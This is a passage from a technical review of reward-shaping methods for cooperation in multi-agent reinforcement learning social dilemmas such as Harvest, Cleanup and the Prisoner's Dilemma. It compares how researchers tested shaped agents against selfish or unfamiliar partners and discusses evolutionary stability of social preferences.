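In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperator raised the group's total, but a selfish policy earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many of the others cooperated. In SocialJax's open version of Harvest, by contrast, an agent did best by holding back when all the others did. The two studies used different versions of the game and different policies, so neither result settles what agents in Harvest-like games will do.

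In Clean Up, both kinds of policy cleaned the river, but the cooperative ones started cleaning at a lower level of pollution. The group's total reward jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

These mixtures pair cooperators with selfish strangers but not with cooperative ones, because all the cooperators in a game came from the same training run. Adding cooperators from a second run would show how much of the cooperators' return depended on having trained together.

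In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 point to the eater, a green one gives 2 points split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points split among everyone except the eater. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Surprisingly, the policies that ate more green mushrooms generally earned more for themselves over a whole episode, even though a green mushroom brings its eater only 0.4 points and red looks like the selfish choice. They earned more because the other agents ate the green mushrooms that grew later, and everyone shared those points.

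PPO did not find the better policy when it trained five agents together from the start, because the benefit arrives long after an agent eats the mushroom. It succeeded without any shared reward when the researchers began with fewer players, where a green mushroom gives its eater a larger reward. Mixing the frozen policies shows that the selfish agents were playing badly. Without that test, a designer who added a prosocial reward to this game and saw cooperation rise could easily have concluded that the agents were sacrificing something for the group.

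### Language models

Tests with unfamiliar partners have since moved to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which agents played in a text-based simulated world. Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, but hidden scenarios decided the result. An agent had to work out both what cooperation meant in each new situation and whom to trust, so it could fail by getting either one wrong.

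Piche and colleagues studied three two-player games: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its name and labels disguised, a game of dividing items, and a version of the dividing game in which the players exchange messages. They trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each on its own reward, and all became greedy. The trained models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model not trained on the games, because it cooperated too readily. Its cooperation came from its general training rather than an added reward, but unfamiliar partners could exploit it just as they could exploit an agent with a fixed concern for others.

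The agents that resisted exploitation had trained with Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning rule instead of adding a reward for fairness. The rule makes an agent more likely to take actions that help its partner if the agent has been doing well lately, and less likely if it has been doing badly. These agents cooperated with one another and punished greedy players. Even after one stopped learning, it resisted exploitation by a partner that kept learning.

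Piche and colleagues also define a variant that trains each model on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to a prosocial reward with equal weights. Their set-up already includes the partners needed to test such a model. The greedy agents can serve as selfish strangers, and an untrained model that readily cooperates can serve as the unfamiliar cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tester would have to measure how often the trained model cooperates as well as its score, because it could raise its score by defecting against the cooperative partner.

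## Choose added rewards that hold up against selfish partners

An agent that cooperates whatever its partners do can score well in its own group but badly with strangers, as Melting Pot's prosocial agents did when they met defectors. To fix this, a designer needs a method that makes cooperation depend on the partner's behavior. Researchers have proposed several such methods but tested them in very different ways. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the partners were unshaped, whether they kept learning, and whose returns the researchers counted.

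### Always cooperating

Morri and colleagues compare an agent that always cooperates with one that sometimes stops. Both use Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), which changes how an agent values its actions but leaves its reward alone. The agent learns a Q-function, $Q(s,a,b)$, which estimates its own future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while its partner takes action $b$. It also learns to predict the partner's response $\hat b(a)$ to each action it might take. The cooperative policy then relies on

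$$Q^{C}(s,a,b)=Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\,Q(s,\hat b(a),a).$$

The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, estimates what the agent would earn if the players swapped actions, with the agent taking the partner's predicted action and the partner taking $a$. This lets the agent consider its partner's welfare without seeing the partner's rewards. The swap requires both players to have the same actions available and to rank the outcomes in the same order, but it still worked when their payoffs differed in size.

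Morri and colleagues paired an agent that always used this policy with an ordinary PPO learner, which trained on its own reward. They used repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that number. If not, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. The pair does best if both name 10, but each player gains by going just below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

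| Average reward | Always-cooperative agent | Its selfish partner | Each of two selfish learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma, the partner exploited the cooperative agent, which earned less than a selfish learner would have in its place while the partner earned more. In the Stag Hunt, both players earned more than two selfish learners did. The players' scores fit a partner that joined the hunt in about 78 per cent of rounds, since an agent that always hunted would then average 2.9 and its partner 3.8. The hunter's score varied widely between runs, so some partners probably joined almost every hunt and others rarely did.

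### The switching rule

The other RQA agent also learns a defecting policy, which uses the same formula with a minus sign before the last term. Under this policy, the agent tries to raise its own reward and lower its partner's. The agent switches between its two policies as follows.

1. It starts with the cooperative policy and a running score $G$ of zero.
2. After each step, it works out a shortfall $\delta$. This is the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value given what the partner actually did.
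3. It adds the shortfall to the score, but never lets the score fall below zero: $G_t=\max(0,\,G_{t-1}+\delta_t)$.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the agent resets it to zero and uses the defecting policy for $K$ steps, during which it does not track shortfalls.
5. It then returns to the cooperative policy and goes back to step 2.

The term for the partner's welfare uses the partner's predicted action, not its actual one, so it cancels out of the shortfall. The score therefore measures only the agent's own losses.

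Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, looks only at the current round, and expects full cooperation. Each defection by its partner then adds 3 to the score. With a threshold of 5, the agent tolerates one defection and starts punishing after the second. If $K=4$, a partner that always defects gets 4 points twice and 1 point four times. That averages 2 per round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With $K=1$, its average would be exactly 3, so it would have no reason to change.

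Tolerance also benefits a careful defector. If the cooperative policy cooperates only 90 per cent of the time, each defection by the partner adds 2.7 to the score and each cooperative move subtracts 0.3. A partner could then gain 0.1 points per round by defecting once every ten rounds, without ever reaching the threshold.

Morri and colleagues tested the rule in two ways. In one, they trained both policies beforehand and froze them, while the selfish partner kept learning. In the other, the RQA agent learned both policies while playing with its partner.

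| Joint reward | Two selfish learners | Frozen switching agent and selfish learner | Learning switching agent and selfish learner | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

These are totals for the pair, but in the first two games they are enough to rule out exploitation. A pair can average almost 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if both players cooperate nearly all the time, which gives them about 3 each. The Traveler's Dilemma is less clear because the pair's total is always twice the lower number, even though the player with the lower number earns 4 points more whenever the numbers differ. A total of 16.8 could mean that each player earned 8.4 or that one earned nearly 4 points more than the other.

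The rule was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4-by-5 grid, where agents can also zap each other out of action for five steps. Joint reward was 14 for two selfish learners, 16 for a selfish learner with a switching agent, and 18 for a selfish learner with an always-cooperative agent. The order is uncertain because each pairing had only five runs, with spreads of up to 5 points. The switching agent got its partner to clean more, but it attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, roughly twice as many as the always-cooperative agent. Morri and colleagues suggest that switching helps less when the main problem is coordination.

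The total was higher with steady cooperation, but the selfish learner may still have exploited the cooperative agent. The selfish learner collected two and a half times as many apples with the always-cooperative agent as with another selfish learner, and the study does not report the cooperative agent's return.

RQA requires a model of the partner, two policies instead of one, and suitable values for the threshold and the length of the punishment. The agents in these experiments also saw the full state of the game. Morri and colleagues did not test the switching agent with unfamiliar partners who cooperate, so it is unclear how often it would punish one by mistake.

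### Rewards for reciprocating

A designer can also reward an agent directly for treating others as they treat it. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents called imitators to match a selfish learner's "niceness". An imitator's added reward is

$$-\left(N_{\text{imitator}}-N_{\text{partner}}\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is a running total of how much a player's recent actions have helped others. An action from 14 steps ago counts about half as much as a new one. Because the difference is squared, an imitator also gets a penalty for being nicer than its partner, which gives it a reason to stop cooperating with a defector.

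In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand. In Cleanup, niceness was the amount of waste a player removed, and in Harvest it depended on how many other apples were near the ones a player ate. In the other version, each imitator learned to estimate how its partner's actions affected its own future reward, then applied the same estimates to its own actions. This version assumes that the two players have interchangeable roles and that the imitator can see its partner's states and actions.

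Eccles and colleagues trained one selfish learner and four imitators together in Cleanup and Harvest. Both versions produced much higher collective returns than groups of selfish learners. In a typical Cleanup episode, the selfish agent occasionally went to the river and several imitators followed, which made cleaning worthwhile for the selfish agent.

The selfish agent in this test received no added reward and kept learning, but it faced four imitators. A single imitator among four selfish learners would have much less influence. The study also reports returns only for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the selfish agent earned more than the imitators.

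Eccles and colleagues then ran something close to a withdrawal test. They took a selfish agent that had learned to clean alongside imitators, filled the game with copies of it, and continued training. Cleaning and collective return soon fell because the imitators that had made cleaning worthwhile were gone.

When agents used only the part of the method that copies the partner's policy, groups did no better than selfish learners, because an agent that changes slowly over many episodes gives its partner no response within an episode. Matching niceness without copying the policy worked in some runs but not others.

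Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built agents called Reciprocators, which keep a balance of help and harm. Let $v^{\text{in}}$ be the effect of the partner's action on the Reciprocator's expected return, compared with the average over the actions the partner might have taken. Let $v^{\text{out}}$ be the effect of the Reciprocator's action on the partner, measured in the same way. The balance and the added reward are

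$$B_t=B_{t-1}+v^{\text{in}}_t-v^{\text{out}}_t, \qquad r^{\text{added}}_t=B_{t-1}\,v^{\text{out}}_t.$$

Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and only the current round counts. Cooperating then raises the other player's payoff by 1.5 compared with the average, and defecting lowers it by 1.5. If the Reciprocator cooperates while its partner defects, the balance goes from zero to −3. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets an added reward of 4.5 for defecting and −4.5 for cooperating. If it defects and its partner cooperates, the balance returns to zero.

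Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators with selfish partners that were learning at the same time. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where all scores are negative, two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. When a selfish learner played with a Reciprocator, both did much better, averaging −1.06 and −1.03 respectively. The researchers also tested MFOS, an opponent that uses repeated training runs to learn how to influence other learners. MFOS scored −0.65 when playing a selfish learner, which scored −1.88, but only −0.98 when playing a Reciprocator, which scored −1.06.

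These results come from a version of the game in which agents learned from exact expected returns. When they learned from sampled episodes instead, the Reciprocator first taught its partner to cooperate, then alternated between exploiting it and cooperating with it. Zhou and colleagues explain that a partner who always cooperates becomes predictable. Its cooperation is then no better than its average, so it adds nothing to the balance, and the Reciprocator's own payoff drives its behavior. A tester who stopped training during a cooperative phase would miss this cycle.

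In Coins, a selfish learner took more coins of its own colour when paired with a Reciprocator, and both earned positive returns. The learner still collected coins at close to the best possible rate, so the Reciprocator had changed which coins the learner took without blocking it. However, all the tests had two players, the Reciprocators saw the full state and the other player's rewards, and the researchers set the weight of the added reward by hand.

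### Training under changing social preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents different social preferences in every training episode and then tested them with none. The method divides the agents into random groups whose members share rewards in random proportions. Each agent gets a noisy reading of who shares with whom, and the amount of noise varies by agent. An agent that can't tell whether its partner shares rewards with it has to judge by what the partner does.

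In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives its partner 4. In a single round, an agent therefore prefers to cooperate if it weights its partner's reward more than half as much as its own. Two agents share rewards in half of the training episodes. When they do, their random weights meet this condition three times out of four. Each agent therefore has a direct reason to cooperate in about three out of eight episodes, so it meets both willing and unwilling partners during training.

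For the test, Baker removed the shared rewards and the noise and stopped the agents from learning. They mostly cooperated with copies of themselves, and defected more against a policy that always defects than against one that always cooperates. Agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. The test does not show whether the cooperative agents would keep cooperating if they continued learning from their own rewards.

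The fixed partners could not search for weaknesses, and Baker counted defections instead of returns. In one analysis, an agent was classed as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defector than against the cooperator. An agent could meet that standard by defecting in two of ten rounds against a constant defector and still lose 2 points in each of the other eight.

The uneven noise was essential in this game. When both agents got identical readings, they learned to always defect. When they had the same amount of noise but different readings, they learned to cooperate, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Having agents sometimes play with older versions of one another also helped, which exposed them to more varied behaviour.

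When three players took turns playing in pairs, some agents learned to use reputation. An agent that had only watched a fixed partner play with someone else usually responded correctly when it first met that partner. Agents had more trouble telling a cooperator from a defector over a longer history, and succeeded only when they frequently played against older versions of the agents.

Baker also trained groups in Cleanup and Harvest and got high collective returns, but the noise made no difference there, and every agent had the same training. Those results therefore don't show that the agents could resist a selfish partner in these larger games.

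The method can require a lot of computation. Oasis, a survival game with enough food for two of its three agents, took millions of episodes of training on eight GPUs and 2,000 CPUs. Two of the agents learned to team up and keep the third away from the food, and one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths. A designer who wants the whole group to cooperate would have to check whether any agent is being excluded.

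### Rewards that evolve

In the methods so far, the designer decides how agents should respond to one another. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) left more of this to evolution. Each agent's added reward came from a small neural network that took every player's smoothed rewards as input. The agents learned their policies during play, while the reward networks' weights evolved more slowly through copying and mutation. Fitness was always measured by extrinsic return, so a reward network could not spread just by giving its agent a large added reward.

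For each episode of Cleanup or Harvest, the researchers drew five agents from a population of 50. When they drew the agents at random and scored each reward network by the return of the agent using it, the networks gave no benefit in Cleanup and only a moderate one in Harvest. This is indirect evidence that a disposition to cooperate gives an agent no net benefit when any of its partners may be selfish.

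Two changes solved the problem. The first ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. This grouping had no effect without the reward networks, but worked very well with them. The second gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total return. This worked even when the players were drawn at random, and matched the returns of inequity aversion.

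Neither change makes an agent safe with selfish partners. Matchmaking keeps such partners away, and a shared reward network gives every player in the game the same added reward. Wang and colleagues did not test their shared-reward agents in games with agents trained without added rewards.

Matchmaking may still suit a designer who controls who plays with whom, but it needs a reliable measure of cooperation. In Harvest, the researchers counted an agent as more cooperative if it earned less than the group average, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would also rank highly. The method also assumes that agents can see one another's rewards and requires a large population and long training.

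### Punishment that others can leave to you

Punishment can make defection unprofitable, but someone has to pay for it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in a public goods game. Contributors each pay 1 point into a fund, which is tripled and split equally among everyone who takes part. Defectors pay nothing. Punishers contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Agents can also stay out of the game and receive a fixed 1 point.

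Let $p_C$, $p_D$ and $p_P$ be the shares of contributors, defectors and punishers. If everyone takes part, they earn

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{contributor:}\quad & 3(p_C+p_P)-1,\\
\text{defector:}\quad & 3(p_C+p_P)-2p_P,\\
\text{punisher:}\quad & 3(p_C+p_P)-1-0.35\,p_D.
\end{aligned}$$

With 60 per cent punishers, 20 per cent contributors and 20 per cent defectors, a contributor earns 1.4, a punisher 1.33 and a defector 1.2. Defectors earn the least, but punishers still earn less than contributors, because contributors get the same protection without having to punish anyone. Learners therefore drift from punishing to contributing. Once punishers make up less than half the group, defectors earn more than contributors, and cooperation breaks down. Dong and colleagues call these punishers exploitable.

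Their unexploitable punishers also fine contributors who don't punish. In the same group, a contributor would then earn 0.2 and a punisher 1.26, so contributors have a reason to start punishing. But by these formulas, punishers earn more than defectors only if they make up over 57 per cent of a group in which everyone takes part. In the learning runs that Dong and colleagues plot, only one of three populations reached stable cooperation.

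"Unexploitable" here means only that other cooperators can't leave the punishing to someone else. A punisher can still do badly among selfish partners. If it is alone in a group of defectors, it gives up reward to contribute and to fine them, and gets little back.

Instead of fining contributors, Dong and colleagues tried homophily, a tendency for agents that behave alike to become more alike. In the simple game, contributors and punishers sometimes switched to whichever of the two types was more common. This made stable cooperation possible again, but even when the tendency was strong, only about 40 per cent of the possible starting mixes led to it.

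For Cleanup and Harvest, the researchers let agents reward or fine one another at a small cost. They also penalised agents during training when those doing similar work gave different incentives. Groups of up to ten agents learned to cooperate within about 5 million steps, and removing the penalty greatly reduced their returns, especially in the larger groups. Agents trained with inequity aversion or social influence did worse, but the comparison favours fast learners, because social influence typically needs about 100 million steps, as Dong and colleagues note.

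Every agent had the homophily penalty, and the results are group totals. An unshaped agent would not have this penalty, so it could benefit from the incentives and leave the burden of providing them to others. Homophily is meant to solve this problem, but the experiments do not show whether it would still work with one selfish member in the group. Training was also slow, taking about 115 hours for ten agents.

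### Comparing the tests

| Method | Partners in the main test | Partners learned? | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching RQA, Morri and colleagues | One selfish learner | Yes | Joint reward |
| Imitators, Eccles and colleagues | One selfish learner among four imitators | Yes | Group return |
| Reciprocators, Zhou and colleagues | One selfish learner | Yes | Each player's return in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
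| Changing preferences, Baker | Fixed cooperators and fixed defectors | No | Number of defections |
| Evolved rewards, Wang and colleagues | Agents from the same population | Yes | Group return |
| Homophily, Dong and colleagues | Agents with the same training | Yes | Group return |

The most direct evidence of holding up against selfish learners comes from the switching agent and the Reciprocators, though mainly in two-player games with small payoff tables. In Cleanup and Harvest, the best evidence comes from the imitators, but with only one selfish agent in the group. In all three cases, the shaped agent changes its behaviour when its partner defects, which later hurts the partner. Baker's agents respond in a similar way, but they were tested only against fixed policies.

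### Where responding to the partner fails

In a two-player game, an agent knows who defected and can direct its response at that player. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players for this reason. In a larger group, an agent that stops cooperating hurts everyone. If the four contributors in the earlier five-player public goods game stop contributing in response to one free rider, the free rider loses 2 points, but each contributor also loses 1. The other players may also mistake a contributor that stops as a punishment for another defector.

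Agents can fine a single player, but those without an added reward such as envy can leave the fining to others. Learning is also harder in larger groups. Each reciprocator keeps a balance for every partner, so a group of ten would need 90 balances. An agent that can reward, fine or ignore each of nine others has 19,683 combinations to choose from at every step. Dong and colleagues avoid evaluating every combination by estimating the value of each incentive separately.

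**Defection can be hard to see.** The switching agent and the Reciprocators see the whole game, while an agent in the usual version of Cleanup sees only a small window around itself. An agent in the apple field may be unable to tell whether a partner outside that window is cleaning the river or doing nothing. In Harvest, an agent can't tell whether a partner is overharvesting just from seeing it eat an apple.

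Baker warns that agents playing tit-for-tat may never recover from an error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, one accidental defection makes two such players take turns defecting. Each then averages 2 points per round instead of 3, and a second accident can leave them both defecting. A more tolerant rule avoids this, but it also lets a partner occasionally defect on purpose without retaliation.

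**In games where coordination is the main problem**, punishing a partner may not help it learn to cooperate. In Cleanup, a partner may fail to clean because it hasn't yet learned that cleaning makes apples grow. Zapping the partner doesn't teach it that, and removes a possible cleaner for a while. In the Stag Hunt, a partner that hasn't yet learned to hunt may need to meet a reliable hunter many times, and each punishment leaves fewer chances for them to meet.

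Reciprocity can also make it harder for agents to divide the work. Eccles and colleagues point out that the policies with the highest collective return in Cleanup involve some agents staying at the river while others eat. An imitator that matches others' cleaning would treat a full-time harvester as a defector, even if the group does better with one.

A designer can therefore use the equilibrium check described earlier to help choose a method. A steady prosocial reward may be enough in a Stag Hunt, but a Prisoner's Dilemma needs one that responds to defection.

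## Decide whether the result shows skill at cooperating

When reward rises as a group trains with added social rewards, researchers can conclude that the group has reached a good outcome, that the agents have learned the practical skills behind it (such as leaving for the river before the apples run out), or that each agent can tell when cooperation is beneficial, and with whom. A group can reach a good outcome without the skills or the judgement, so a tester needs separate evidence for each claim.

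Extrinsic reward shows whether the outcome was good, as long as the tester reports each agent's return, but it shows little about the agents' abilities. For example, five agents repeating fixed routes could collect plenty of apples without reacting to the waste or to one another, if one of the routes happens to pass along the river.

The tester can check a practical skill by freezing an agent and putting it in situations that call for the skill, while keeping its partners' behaviour the same. To test the timing of cleaning, episodes could start with waste covering 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the river. An agent with good timing leaves the field sooner when the river is dirtier, while an agent on a fixed schedule leaves at the same step every time. Removing the added rewards is a poor test of skill, because an agent that stops cleaning may still know how. The tester can check this by briefly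 restoring a reward for cleaning. If the agent returns to its old standard within a few episodes, it still had the skill and had stopped only because the incentive was gone.

Testing an agent's judgement requires partners that behave differently from one another. The best evidence comes from fixing the agent's policy and pairing it with conditional cooperators and defectors it did not encounter in training. Training the agent alongside partners that receive no added social rewards gives weaker evidence, because its policy keeps changing as it trains.

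### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that shaped cooperation shows no skill at all:

1. The added reward makes cooperation the best choice for each agent.
2. Ordinary learning methods find whatever is best for each agent.
3. So the group's cooperation shows only that the learning methods work.

The first premise is true of a strong enough prosocial reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is less accurate for guilt, which leaves mutual defection as a second equilibrium, and for social influence, which does not reward cooperation itself. Withdrawing the added reward is also relevant to this premise, because cooperation that lasts without the reward doesn't depend on it.

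The second premise is often false. Selfish learners fail to learn to hunt together in risky Stag Hunts, and in Externality Mushrooms they missed a cooperative policy that would have earned them more reward. Reaching cooperation can therefore be an achievement even when the reward favours it. But it is an achievement of the training method, and the agents may still have learned nothing about their partners.

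Even if both premises are true, they don't justify the word "only" in the conclusion. Knowing how an agent learned its behavior isn't enough to determine what it can do. For example, a program can learn to play chess even if it is trained with a reward for winning.

In Cleanup, one agent might clean the river whatever the others do, while another stops cleaning when its partners free ride. In a group where nobody free rides, the two agents produce the same record and earn the same reward.

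The sceptic is right that the unconditional cleaner has shown no judgement about partners. It may still be an expert at cleaning, which a designer could use in a team with a common reward. The conditional cleaner is a harder case for the sceptic, who could reply that its reward also explains why it stops cleaning. Guilt, for example, gives an agent little reason to clean for partners who are eating more than it is. That may well be how the agent learned to stop, but the ability is also useful under the game's own reward, because the agent avoids working for partners who give nothing back.

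This defence of the conditional cleaner assumes that it responds to free riding, but it might respond only to having fewer apples than its partners. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary play because free riders usually do have more apples. Hughes and colleagues note as a limitation that their agents act on outcomes rather than predictions, which can mislead the agents when outcomes depend heavily on chance.

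A tester can find out whether an agent responds to its partner's conduct or income by using scripted partners and varying whether they clean and whether they have more apples than the agent. An agent that responds to conduct stops cleaning for any free rider, however many apples it has. An agent that responds to income stops cleaning for a partner that cleans but has more apples through luck, and keeps cleaning for a free rider that has fewer because it is bad at finding them.

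### All learned behaviour comes from some reward

One objection to the sceptic's argument is that it would also apply to people. They learn from rewards too, and may have evolved a taste for fairness, but we don't conclude that a fair person has no social skill.

Work on the origin of rewards supports part of this objection. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, come from inside the animal. They conclude that no sharp computational line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Some rewarded behaviours, such as eating, contribute more directly to evolutionary success than others, such as play and exploration. On this view, a behaviour isn't fake just because a built-in reward produced it.

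The sceptic can accept this and still ask for evidence of something beyond the reward. Hughes and colleagues built three small games that show why. In each, two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing buttons. In the first game, all the apples start in the left-hand room, and the agent there can send the ones it hasn't eaten to the other room. In the second, the left-hand agent starts with twice as many apples as its partner and can add more to its partner's room without giving anything up. In the third, the agent with fewer apples can remove the other's remaining apples but doesn't get them.

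Selfish agents had no reason to press any of the buttons. Guilty agents often gave apples away, even in the game where giving could only reduce their own total. Envious agents destroyed the richer agent's apples and gained none themselves. The guilty agents behaved similarly to people in the Dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Most people give between 10 and 50 per cent.

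These games reveal a preference but require almost no skill. Giving takes one button press, and the other player can't respond, so the giver has no behavior to judge. Similarly, a person who gives money to a stranger has shown generosity, but we would have to watch that person deal with helpful and selfish partners to learn whether they can tell the two apart.

### Shaping may repair learning

Another objection is that unshaped agents may fail because they can't connect their actions with consequences that arrive much later. Delaying the inequity penalties removed their benefit, which suggests that they helped largely by giving timely feedback. If so, shaping may have made agents better at pursuing the same aim.

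Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a general account of how this can happen. They separate the reward that an agent learns from and the measure by which the designer judges it, which they call fitness. The optimal reward problem is to find

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big],$$

where $r$ is a possible reward, $h_r$ is the whole history of an agent that learns from $r$ in a randomly chosen environment, and $F$ scores that history for fitness. The possible rewards include one that simply pays out fitness as it arises. The best reward therefore can't do worse than that one, and it may do better.

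In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry. Water added no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. Some other rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent ate too little. Strong fairness penalties had a similar effect in the experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, where they stopped agents from harvesting.

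An added reward can build a skill before it is useful. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues gave an agent two boxes that contained food only during the second half of its life. The best reward they found encouraged the agent to open the boxes from the start, so it already knew how to reach and open them when the food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the boxes, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one.

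Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that added rewards can compensate for an agent's limits. An agent that could learn and plan perfectly wouldn't need a penalty for being thirsty, because it would work out for itself that it has to drink before it can eat.

In a social dilemma, an added reward can also work by changing what the partners learn. To separate this effect from better learning by the agent itself, a tester can train a shaped agent and an unshaped one with identical sets of partners whose policies are frozen. If the shaped agent earns more extrinsic reward with the frozen partners, the added reward has helped it learn. If it earns more only when the partners are also learning, the added reward has probably worked by influencing them. If it earns less with both frozen and learning partners, the added reward has led it away from maximizing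 its own extrinsic reward.

Only an advantage with frozen partners directly supports the objection that shaping repaired the agents' learning. Suppose, as in the invented example from the section on scoring, that a cleaner would get four times as much extrinsic reward by moving to the field. If it became better at learning from extrinsic reward, it would learn to leave the river.

The answer also depends on whose reward counts as fitness. A penalty that gets an agent to clean may be a poor choice if $F$ is that agent's return but an excellent one if $F$ is the group's. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast when they evolved rewards.

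### Agents meant to help at their own expense

A designer may want an agent that gives up reward to help others. Such an agent can earn a low individual return without failing, and it may be working as intended when a selfish partner exploits it. Melting Pot's prosocial agents often left unfamiliar partners better off, even when their own scores were poor.

The tester should then measure what others gain for each point the agent gives up, compared with an unshaped agent in the same place. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and its partner gains 3. An agent that loses 1 point by wandering into a wall gives up the same amount, but no one else gains anything.

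An agent can benefit others without being skilled at cooperating. In the Harvest runs that Jaques and colleagues excluded, an agent helped its group by never learning to collect apples. A skilled helper should help more when its help is worth more. For instance, it should clean the river when several others are waiting in the field, but not when nobody is there to eat the apples.

Even a generous agent needs to judge which partners to help. A designer may be happy for an agent to clean for partners who can't reach the river, but not for partners who would clean if the agent stopped.

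### Judging a preference by what it earns

Economists can judge a preference by how well people who have it do in material terms, compared with people who lack it. This standard avoids arguments about where the preference came from. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, credit this "indirect evolutionary approach" to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, who introduced it in 1992.

In these models, each player maximises its own utility, which may include guilt, altruism or spite, and the players reach an equilibrium given those preferences. The modeller then counts only material payoffs, and the preferences of players who earn more become more common. A preference is evolutionarily stable if players who have it earn more than any small group of newcomers with a different one.

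For shaped agents, utility corresponds to the training reward, and material payoff corresponds to the extrinsic return. The approach therefore addresses the same question as comparing $R_s(k)$ with $R_u(k-1)$ in mixed training, but over many generations.

The answer depends heavily on whether players can see one another's preferences. Suppose players from a large population are paired at random to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Some players have a social preference and the rest are selfish. Prosocial players give their partner's payoff a weight above 1/3. Guilty players have a guilt weight of 0.5 and cooperate wherever an equilibrium allows it. Each cell gives the average payoff of players with the social preference, followed by that of selfish players.

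| Share with the social preference | Prosocial, visible or hidden | Guilty, hidden | Guilty, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4, 3.4 | 2.4, 3.4 | 2.6, 1 |
| 60% | 1.8, 2.8 | 1.8, 2.8 | 2.2, 1 |
| 40% | 1.2, 2.2 | 1, 1 | 1.8, 1 |
| 5% | 0.15, 1.15 | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1 |

The prosocial players cooperate with everyone, so they always earn 1 point less than the selfish players and eventually die out. Visibility doesn't help them, because they don't act on what they see.

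Hidden guilt also becomes less common while players who feel it are in the majority. Once they make up less than half the population, they expect too many defectors and stop cooperating. They then earn as much as selfish players, so guilt can persist, but their behaviour doesn't reveal it.

In this game, guilt spreads even if only a small share of players start with it, as long as players can tell who has it. Guilty players get 3 points when they cooperate with one another and 1 point when they defect against selfish players. Selfish players get 1 point against everyone, so guilty players score higher on average.

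Trained agents can't usually inspect one another's reward functions, so they have to infer a partner's preferences from how it acts. Whether a cooperative preference survives therefore depends on how well agents make this inference, which the frozen-partner test measures. Selfish agents also have a reason to imitate guilty ones, because a selfish player that is mistaken for a guilty one earns 4 points from a guilty partner instead of 1.

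Visible preferences can be profitable without being kind. Alger and Weibull mention firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm earns more profit if its manager's contract rewards sales as well as profit and rival managers know about it. The rivals can then expect the manager to produce more, so they do better to produce less.

### Recognising one's own kind

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* recounts a result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) about players who can have any preference. In their model, if players can see one another's preferences, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome, because newcomers could invade an inefficient one with a "secret handshake". Suppose a few newcomers enter a population where everyone defects. They recognise one another, cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. They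 earn 3 points from each other and 1 from the residents, so they do better than the residents, who always earn 1.

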